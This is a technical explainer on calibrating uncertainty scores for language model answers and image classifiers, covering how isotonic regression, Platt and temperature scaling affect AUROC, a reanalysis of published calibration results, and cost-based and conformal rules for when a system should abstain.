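The right answer has the higher raw score in 9,300 of the 20,000 pairs. The 5,400 pairs whose two answers share a bin are ties and count half, which adds 2,700. AUROC is (9,300 + 2,700) / 20,000 = 0.60.

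The raw score misorders most of the pairs that combine the second and third bins. It ranks the third bin last, but the right answer is in the third bin in 4,200 of these pairs and in the second in only 1,200. Isotonic regression cannot swap the bins, but it can pool them at an accuracy of 0.55. All 5,400 pairs then become ties, which count as half, so they contribute 2,700 instead of 1,200 and AUROC rises to 0.675. A map that can reorder the bins, such as histogram binning, ranks the third above the second, which orders 4,200 of the pairs correctly and raises AUROC to 0.75.

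| Map | Estimates for the three bins | AUROC | Error rate when answering two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, or Platt scaling with a positive slope | in the raw order | 0.60 | 35% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.9, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.675 | 27.5% |
| Free reordering | 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.75 | 20% |

The error rate for isotonic regression assumes that the system chooses at random among tied answers. When two neighbouring bins are in the wrong order, pooling them recovers exactly half of the possible gain in AUROC. Pooling is more cautious than swapping them, because it does only half the damage if the reversal arose by chance.

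The larger the reversal, the fewer labels are needed to justify a swap. Here the gap between the two bins is 0.30. With 100 labels in each bin, that is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. With ten in each, it is only 1.4 standard errors, and a team would do better to keep the raw order until it has more labels. Even a real reversal may come from the mix of tasks in the sample, and it can then vanish when the mix changes.

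Most reversals are also smaller than this one. In the previous section's four-bin example, with accuracies of 90%, 60%, 75% and 40%, swapping the middle two bins would raise AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.73.

### Ties

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it often gives them the same score. Among the six answers, the wrong one at 0.85 and the right one at 0.80 both get a score of 0.5. They were the only pair in the wrong order, so tying them raises AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94. Ties created this way can't lower AUROC on the answers used for fitting, because the algorithm merges only neighbouring blocks whose observed accuracies are in the wrong order. They can lower it on new answers, because the method may tie answers that the raw score had ranked correctly.

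The two-bin histogram has no calibration error on the six answers, but ties reduce its AUROC to only 0.67. It gives the right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 the same score as the wrong one at 0.85.

Ties also limit how many questions a threshold can select. After isotonic regression, the system can answer two, four or six of the questions, but not three. AURC then depends on how ties are broken. It is 0.247 if the raw score breaks the tie, 0.192 if the right answer happens to come first, and 0.219 on average if the choice is random. Breaking ties by the raw score restores the original order while keeping the corrected probabilities, which is usually sensible unless the labels show a real reversal among the tied questions.

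### Maps that reorder answers by accident

Temperature scaling looks like a strictly increasing map of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and with two options it is one. With more options, the new MSP depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Consider two questions with four options each:

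| Question | Probabilities | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The second question has the higher confidence before the map is applied and the lower confidence afterward. Taking square roots raises small probabilities relative to large ones, and the second question has three options with probabilities large enough for this to reverse the order. The model's choice on each question doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same, but AUROC may go up or down. In this case the map uses all the logits rather than a single score.

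Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem. If one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.41, and another has two tokens at 0.69, their averages are 0.70 and 0.69. Applying Platt scaling with w = 2 and b = 0 to each token before averaging changes the first answer's tokens to almost 1 and 0.33, with an average of 0.66, and both of the second answer's tokens to 0.83. This reverses the order, although the map is strictly increasing. Applying the same map after averaging gives 0.84 and 0.83, which preserves the order.

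If calibration changes a score's AUROC, the calibrator did not apply a strictly increasing map to the final score. The likely causes are ties, a map that changes direction, a negative slope, or a map applied to parts of an answer instead of the whole.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers debated calibration and error detection in image classification before language models became the main test case. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that popular calibration methods often made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled images, and used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet110, on CIFAR-10.

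| Training method | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8 | 9.9 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 | 10.7 |
| Mixup | 86.9 | 15.1 |
| Label smoothing | 81.9 | 24.5 |

Focal loss puts less weight on examples that the network already classifies easily, mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had the best average AUROC and AURC with all four networks. It led less consistently on other measures. On ResNet110, for example, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 41% of the wrong ones with mixup, compared with 45% with ordinary training.

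This is consistent with the invariance of rankings because these methods retrain the network, which changes the logits for each image and can put the confidences in any order. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the later and longer version of the work, attributes the damage to the fact that calibration methods often just match average confidence to accuracy. That can lower confidence in right predictions as well as wrong ones, so the two groups overlap more.

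Zhu and colleagues also concluded that temperature scaling, which does not change the network itself, does not improve error detection. Ao and colleagues disagreed. They ranked a ResNet50's predictions on Tiny-ImageNet by entropy, referred the most uncertain images to a hypothetical expert and measured accuracy on the rest. Only temperature scaling and their own variant of it beat the uncalibrated network as the share of referred images grew. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy on the full test set but fell behind once 5% of the images were referred.

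Their variant gives each class k its own temperature,

T_k = T · (1 + γ · m_k),

where m_k is the rescaled average of confidence minus accuracy for that class, and γ is a tuned weight. With a positive γ, overconfident classes get a higher temperature and underconfident ones a lower one. Tiny-ImageNet has many classes, so both methods can reorder predictions, and the class-wise variant also brings in information about each class that the top confidence lacks. The result shows that a suitable correction can help to detect errors. It comes from curves for one network on one dataset, though, and says nothing about strictly increasing maps of a single score.

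Flexible maps can also make calibration worse. In the same work, isotonic regression raised the calibration error of the network DenseNet121 from 3.0% to 26.8% on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Platt scaling raised it to 9.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.4%. The other four networks showed the same pattern. This is likely because software often fits isotonic regression and Platt scaling separately for each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Ao and colleagues had 25,000 images for fitting, or about 25 per class. Fitting one map to the confidence of the chosen class would have used all 25,000 labels.

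### Four maps on language model answers

Yeh and colleagues compared four maps on whole answers from five open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They fitted the maps for their main experiments to the first 30% of each dataset.

The comparison covers three confidence scores. For linguistic confidence, three language models rate how sure the wording of an answer sounds. Token probability is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by perplexity. The third score, called semantic uncertainty, is the share of 20 sampled answers that belong to the largest group with the same meaning.

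Each score comes as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β, instead of a single number. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the confidence, and α + β is larger when the underlying values agree more closely. The maps change only the mean. Besides calibration error, Yeh and colleagues measure what they call Faithfulness Divergence (FD),

FD = (α + β) · KL( Beta(α + y, β + 1 − y) ‖ Beta(α, β) ),

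where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has to move once the label is known. FD is highest when a narrow distribution turns out to be badly wrong. The table gives averages over all models and datasets, and lower is better.

| Map | Calibration error: linguistic | Calibration error: token | Calibration error: semantic | FD: linguistic | FD: token | FD: semantic |
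|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 | 1.487 | 68.879 | 2.112 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.488 | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.685 | 1.646 | 0.718 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.547 | 0.646 | 0.520 |

Platt scaling has the lowest value in five of the six columns, though it ties with histogram binning to three decimals in one of them. Its lead over binning is tiny, and choosing between the two matters far less than calibrating at all. Even temperature scaling, the weakest of the four methods on calibration error, removes more than half of that error. It may trail because it has no shift term. On TruthfulQA, average linguistic confidence was 0.83 and accuracy was 0.49, but a temperature alone cannot bring a confidence of 0.83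 below 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues describe isotonic regression as unstable on small calibration sets. Its calibration error is close to that of the other maps, but its FD is the highest of the four for every score, which is consistent with the weakness at the ends of the staircase. If most answers with an estimate of exactly 1 are right, those estimates hardly affect the average calibration error, but a single wrong answer among them makes the FD enormous.

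On SQuAD 2.0, linguistic confidence had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing, so a learned map could do little more than move every answer's score toward the average accuracy.

A language model then rewrote each answer with hedging phrases that matched the calibrated confidence, and the raters scored the new wording. With linguistic confidence as the input, calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 43% while AUROC went from 0.498 to 0.488. When semantic uncertainty guided the rewriting instead, AUROC rose to 0.588 because semantic uncertainty was a better score for ranking the answers.

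GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models, graded all the answers, including its own, so mutual bias could affect both the fitted maps and the test.

### Corrections to next-token predictions

A map can help only if there is calibration error to correct. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) looked for this error in the next-token predictions of 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. Their simplest correction applies the Platt formula to the probability of the most likely token and rescales the others so that all the probabilities sum to one. They fitted it on half of 96 recent web texts, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

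Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, improved for 44 of the 45 models, by at most 0.044%. It got slightly worse for the largest Delphi model.

The 23 Pythia and Qwen models were already close to calibrated at the token level, with an expected calibration error of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for the top token. In the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, whole answers started with an error of 26 to 28 points. The two figures measure different things, since a model can predict well how a text will continue and still be overconfident that an answer is true. A team therefore cannot use a test of next-token calibration to determine whether its model's answers need a calibrator.

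A two-parameter map may be too simple to correct much of the error, so a small improvement does not prove that little error remains. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also tried corrections to the full distribution. Temperature scaling had almost no effect. Vector scaling, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, and a small neural network with 32 hidden units both did better, but no improvement exceeded 0.34% of the original loss. For these two maps, the researchers used 20 separate texts to choose between the flexible correction, a plain temperature and no correction.

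In an earlier run without that validation check, a network with 256 hidden units slightly lowered the loss on three of seven Pythia models but raised it on the other four by roughly 12% to 24%. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used held-out text to choose between the network and no correction, they selected no correction for all four, so the loss on those models did not change.

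## Do calibrators help the standard scores for language models?

Xu and colleagues tested learned maps directly on seven of the scores from the opening section: perplexity, SAR, semantic entropy, Focus, Attention Score, EigenScore and P(True). These scores need no training, but the researchers' own method fits a calibrator to geometric features, so it could have beaten them just by learning from labels. To check this, the researchers applied the same calibration procedure to each score and measured its ranking again.

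### The experiment

Three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3-8B, answered questions from six datasets. Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, SciQ and GSM8K have come up before. Of the other two, SimpleQuestions-Wikidata consists of questions about single facts from the database Wikidata, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

The researchers used half of the questions in each dataset as a reference set, from which their own method estimates what right and wrong answers typically look like inside the model. They used another 30% to train the calibrator, 10% to set the abstention threshold, and the remaining 10% for testing.

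The calibrator was a set of boosted trees from the XGBoost library, with nothing to stop it from reordering answers.

Other models graded the answers in the two stages described in the opening section. Qwen2.5-7B was the rewriter, and the hallucination detector HHEM-2.1-Open was the first judge. The second stage could change a label from wrong to right but never the reverse, so any wrong answer that the detector passed stayed in the data as correct.

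The table gives AUROC before and after calibration.

| Model | Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | SimpleQuestions | SciQ | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Perplexity | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.70 |
| | SAR | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
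| | Focus | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| | Attention Score | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| | EigenScore | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| | P(True) | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
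| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| | SAR | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| | Focus | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
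| | Attention Score | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| | EigenScore | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| | P(True) | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Perplexity | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
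| | SAR | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| | Focus | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| | Attention Score | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
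| | EigenScore | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| | P(True) | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.53 → 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that calibration does not necessarily improve these scores and often makes them worse, which they see as a sign of overfitting. They think that because the scores are already designed to be monotone in error, a calibrator can learn little more from a single number and mostly amplifies noise.

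### Counting the changes

The paper gives no totals, but by our count, 47 of the 126 AUROC values fell, 47 rose and 32 stayed the same to two decimals. The average change was +0.005. These totals don't show that calibration usually hurts, and they hide how strongly the change depended on how good the score was to begin with.

| Raw AUROC | Pairs | Lower after calibration | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
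| Below 0.50 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 74 | 34 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.70 or above | 33 | 12 | 15 | 6 |

The conclusion fits the 33 strongest cases well. All but one of them changed by at most 0.02, and falls were twice as common as rises. But it doesn't fit the 19 cases with an AUROC below 0.50. A score whose true AUROC is below 0.50 ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, so it can't be monotone in error in the intended direction.

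Calibration does less well on AUPRC, where it lowered 56 values, left 28 unchanged and raised 42, with an average change of −0.005. Splitting the results by score shows where the two measures differ.

| Score | AUROC: lower / equal / higher | Mean change | AUPRC: lower / equal / higher | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11 / 5 / 2 | −0.024 | 12 / 6 / 0 | −0.025 |
| SAR | 7 / 8 / 3 | +0.002 | 8 / 4 / 6 | −0.010 |
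| Semantic entropy | 7 / 8 / 3 | +0.003 | 7 / 7 / 4 | +0.001 |
| Focus | 5 / 2 / 11 | +0.019 | 8 / 3 / 7 | −0.005 |
| Attention Score | 4 / 3 / 11 | +0.034 | 6 / 2 / 10 | +0.018 |
| EigenScore | 5 / 4 / 9 | +0.007 | 6 / 4 / 8 | +0.007 |
| P(True) | 8 / 2 / 8 | −0.003 | 9 / 2 / 7 | −0.020 |

Perplexity lost the most, and Attention Score, the weakest of the seven, gained the most. AUROC and AUPRC can also move in opposite directions on the same answers. For SAR with LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while AUPRC fell from 0.70 to 0.63. AUPRC depends more on the answers ranked most certain, so the trees may have separated right from wrong answers less well there while improving the order further down the list. That would hurt a system that answers only when it is very confident.

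### A score that runs backwards

Calibration's clearest improvement was to Attention Score on GSM8K, where the trees seem to have learned little more than to reverse the score. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, calibration raised AUROC from 0.39 to 0.59, while reversing the score would have given 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. With the other two models, calibration gave 0.54 and 0.53, and reversal would have given 0.53 and 0.54.

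Of the 17 values that started below 0.50 and rose, only two ended more than 0.02 above what flipping the score's sign would have achieved. For the other 15, flipping the sign would work about as well as a calibrator, although a team would still need labels to find out that the flip was necessary.

An AUROC below 0.5 can also come from a programming mistake. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) checked for this by running a random score and a perfect one through its evaluation. The results were 0.495 and 1.000, which confirmed that the evaluation did not reverse the scores. Several methods with an AUROC below 0.5 also gave errors a lower average uncertainty than correct recommendations, which suggests that the scores themselves were reversed on that task.

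Real reversals also occur in question answering. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on 700 questions from seven hard benchmarks. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, had an AUROC of 0.413. Even with only 21% of the answers right, this is about three standard errors below 0.5. Because the figure pools the benchmarks, differences between them may account for part of the reversal.

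### A relation that changes direction

The gain for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA is harder to explain. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, calibration raised its AUROC from 0.48 to 0.72, but reversing the score would have raised it only to 0.52. If the gain is real, accuracy must rise over some ranges of semantic entropy and fall over others. The misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets may explain this. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it in every sample, giving a wrong answer with low entropy. Answers with moderate entropy could then be more accurate than those with low or high entropy.

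Hayes and colleagues saw a similar problem on their hard questions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476. They attribute it partly to models that repeat the same long, wrong line of reasoning in every sample, and partly to the language inference model that groups the answers, which was trained on short sentences and works poorly on several paragraphs. On TriviaQA, the same code gave an AUROC of 0.740.

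But calibration lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy for the other two models that Xu and colleagues tested on the same TruthfulQA questions, from 0.44 to 0.41 and from 0.52 to 0.44. One success in three is weak evidence for a general pattern. A pattern is more plausible for the Focus score on SimpleQuestions-Wikidata, where calibration raised AUROC with all three models, by 0.06, 0.11 and 0.08, each time to well above what reversal could explain. AUPRC also rose with all three.

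### Overfitting on a small dataset

A flexible calibrator can make P(True) worse. On TruthfulQA with Gemma-3-4B, calibration lowered its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.56 and its AUPRC from 0.62 to 0.41. With LLaMA-3-8B, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so the calibrated score ranked answers no better than chance. Platt scaling with a positive slope would have left both AUROC values unchanged.

TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. If Xu and colleagues used all of them, the calibrator was trained on about 245 labels. XGBoost's default settings let each tree split those answers into as many as 64 groups, or about four answers per group. The test set would have had about 82 answers, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.06. The raw and calibrated values come from the same answers, so some but not all of that error cancels out when they are compared.

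This may explain why TruthfulQA accounts for seven of the twelve changes of 0.10 or more. Whether scores improved on TruthfulQA also depended on the model. Six of the seven scores got worse with LLaMA-3-8B, but five got better with LLaMA-3.2-3B. If calibration had a stable effect on these scores, the results for two models from the same family should be more alike.

### What the comparison cannot settle

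The tables by Xu and colleagues have no confidence intervals, and 82 of their 126 changes are no larger than 0.02. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a change of about this size that chance could easily explain. In 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made from images, temperature scaling lowered the AUROC of the model's log-probability from 0.644 to 0.623, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.01. Without the 82 small changes, the tables by Xu and colleagues show 26 rises and 18 falls.

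Some of the rises may also come from calibrators that learned nothing. A calibrator that returns noise has an AUROC of about 0.5, so it appears to improve any raw score whose AUROC was lower. Six of the 17 weak scores that rose ended at 0.49 or 0.50. The other eleven ended between 0.52 and 0.72, so noise does not explain all of the rises, but only four of them ended above 0.55.

Xu and colleagues tested only one learner and did not compare it with a monotone map. This matters because boosted trees are a poor default for calibration. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. In the largest group, 832 experiments on binary classification, XGBoost tended to give worse Brier scores than no calibration. The researchers then modified CatBoost, another boosted-tree library. Limiting the trees to a depth of three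 improved the results, as did requiring the calibrated probability never to fall as the original score rises, and doing both worked best. The experiments included no language models, and the Brier score reflects the probabilities as well as the ranking. Still, the losses in the tables may be due more to unrestricted trees than to calibration in general.

A shallow, monotone calibrator would have prevented most of the harm to P(True), but it couldn't have reversed the direction of Attention Score. Running it alongside a calibrator without the monotone constraint would have separated real changes of direction from overfitting.

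It is also unclear what the calibrators took as input. In the researchers' own method, the trees adjust the confidence of every token, and a formula like perplexity then combines the adjusted values into one score for the answer. The standard scores went through "the same calibration procedure", but P(True) and semantic entropy have only one value per answer, whereas perplexity has one per token. If the trees adjusted those token values individually, the results for perplexity don't test a one-score map. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that rescaling token logits before combining them can reorder answers of different lengths. Long answers would also dominate the training, since a 200-token solution would supply 200 examples with the same label. Token-level calibration would fit the poor results for perplexity, whose AUPRC never rose in 18 attempts,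 but the researchers don't confirm that they used it there.

### Ranking before and after simpler maps

Experiments with simpler maps found smaller changes in AUROC. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had seven models state probabilities for their forecasts, then fitted Platt scaling separately for each model and domain. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for the four models without special training for the task, and by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for the three trained ones. AUROC changed by 0.003 in one case and by less than 0.001 in all the others. It could change at all only because the researchers used cross-fitting, in which each part of the data gets a map learned from the rest, so two forecasts with different maps can change places in the ranking.

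Hayes and colleagues recalibrated the confidence that models state in words, using answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The test set had 1,953 answers from 20 benchmarks.

| Verbalized confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |

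Platt scaling left the ranking unchanged, as it should, and isotonic regression must have gained its 0.034 in AUROC through ties. But isotonic regression's calibration error of 0.009 is suspiciously low. The reported split uses half of the answers to fit the map and half to test it. With about 980 test answers spread evenly over three bins, chance would produce an error of about 0.02 even if the probabilities were perfect. The test may have included some of the answers used for fitting, which would also inflate the AUROC.

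The same researchers also recalibrated a score that already ranked answers well. It came from their own model, Pinocchio, which reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They fitted each map to 100 labels and averaged the results over three models. Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.874, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.866. Both reduced calibration error from about 0.10 to about 0.06. Isotonic regression slightly worsened the ranking of this strong score, although it had improved the ranking of a weaker one, similar to the pattern in Xu and colleagues' tables.

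### The gain in calibration error

Xu and colleagues measured only ranking, so their experiment doesn't capture the main benefit of a one-score map. The other experiments show how large that benefit can be. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tests one of the same models, LLaMA-3.2-3B, and reports the calibration error of its verbalized confidence before and after applying four kinds of map. The researchers fitted each map to half of the answers and tested it on the other half. PopQA asks for facts about people and things, and NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages.

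| Model and dataset | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling did best in three of the four rows and came a close second in the other. Histogram binning increased the error on MMLU, so the choice of calibrator matters even here.

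Calibrators also help token probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, again including LLaMA-3.2-3B, on GSM8K and two other sets of mathematics problems. Platt scaling and isotonic regression generally reduced calibration error on the dataset they were fitted to, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labelled examples.

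*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about the internal activations of other models. Calibrators brought nearly every confidence score to a low calibration error, even scores that were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper explains that the calibrator learns from the labels and that rescaling cannot change the order of the scores. Platt scaling is an exception, because a negative slope reverses the order. Isotonic regression cannot reverse it, so if accuracy falls steadily as confidence rises, it gives every answer the same estimate, the average accuracy.

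## When is a threshold on a raw score enough for abstaining?

If a right answer costs nothing, an error costs E and abstaining costs A, then answering a question with chance of error p has an expected cost of p · E. The system should answer when this is less than A, which means when

p < A / E.

Under Chow's rule, from 1970, a system should answer when its chance of error is below the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the limit is 10%. If the penalty for an error is only 2, the limit is 50%. If the two penalties are equal, the limit is 100% and even a wild guess is worth making. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a benchmark that gives mistakes and abstentions the same score therefore encourages guessing.

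The rule depends only on whether p is above or below the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the limit is 20%. Once we know an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

### Fixed costs need one cut-off

If a score is monotone in error, a single cut-off on the raw score separates the answers worth giving from the rest. Labelled answers can locate it without a calibrator. Suppose 1,000 labelled answers, sorted from low to high uncertainty, form five groups of 200 with error rates of 2%, 6%, 15%, 35% and 70%. For each possible cut-off, we add up what it would have cost:

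| Groups answered | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 800 | 840 | 808 |
| 1–2 | 16 | 600 | **760** | 632 |
| 1–3 | 46 | 400 | 860 | 492 |
| 1–4 | 116 | 200 | 1,360 | **432** |
| all | 256 | 0 | 2,560 | 512 |

The best cut-off comes after the second group when an error costs 10 and after the fourth when it costs 2, as Chow's rule requires. Choosing the cut-off by total cost is also safer than applying Chow's limit to the model's confidence. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites earlier work in which choosing thresholds by total cost beat Chow's rule on real data.

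A single cut-off is enough if the error rate stays below the limit on one side and above it on the other, even if the score isn't monotone everywhere. A reversal matters only if it crosses the limit. This happens in the earlier example of three bins of 100 answers, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, when the penalty is 2 for an error and 1 for a skipped answer. With the best single cut-off, the model answers everything and the total penalty is 200. Skipping only the second bin would reduce it to 180.

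### Varying costs need a probability

Now suppose the penalty for an error is 10 on half of the questions and 2 on the other half, and the five groups have the same error rates in both halves. The best single cut-off then gives a total penalty of 676 per 1,000 questions, and using a separate cut-off for each kind of question reduces it to 596. A team that knows both penalties can still set these cut-offs without a calibrator.

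A threshold on a raw score is not enough when the penalties differ for every question. Each question then has its own limit on the chance of error, and the system has to know whether a score means a 4% or a 15% chance. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes this general case, in which the penalty for abstaining depends on the input and the optimal rule uses the probability of each class. For example, an answer with a 15% chance of error has an expected penalty of 1.5 if the penalty for an error is 10, and 0.3 if it is 2. If the penalty for abstaining is 1, the system should withhold the answer in the first case and give it in the second. If it wrongly put the chance of error at 5%, it would answer in both cases.

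Combining a score with other evidence also requires a probability. Suppose an independent check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an answer with a 15% chance of error passes, that chance falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.765), or 5.6%, and the answer is now worth giving even when an error carries a penalty of 10. A perplexity of 1.41 can't be used in this calculation, and a doctor who sees that number next to an answer can't combine it with other evidence either.

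### Conformal abstention, step by step

Many teams can't quantify the harm of an error, so they set a target instead, such as answering half of all questions or keeping errors below 10% of the answers given. Conformal methods use a set of calibration questions to choose a threshold for such a target. They can apply the threshold to the raw score, without a learned calibrator. They assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if all of them are random draws from the same source.

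The conformal abstention method of Xu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose 1 − α, the share of questions that the system should answer.
2. Score the model's answers to n calibration questions and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Answer a new question if its uncertainty score is at most τ, and abstain otherwise.
4. Count the right answers among the n and call this number c. If k of them have scores of at most τ, set 1 − β = k / (c + 1), which is almost exactly the share of right answers that the threshold keeps.

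The guarantee on the share answered follows from step 2. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks among the others, so the system answers with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With n = 1,000 and 1 − α = 0.5, the threshold is the 501st score and the probability is 501/1,001.

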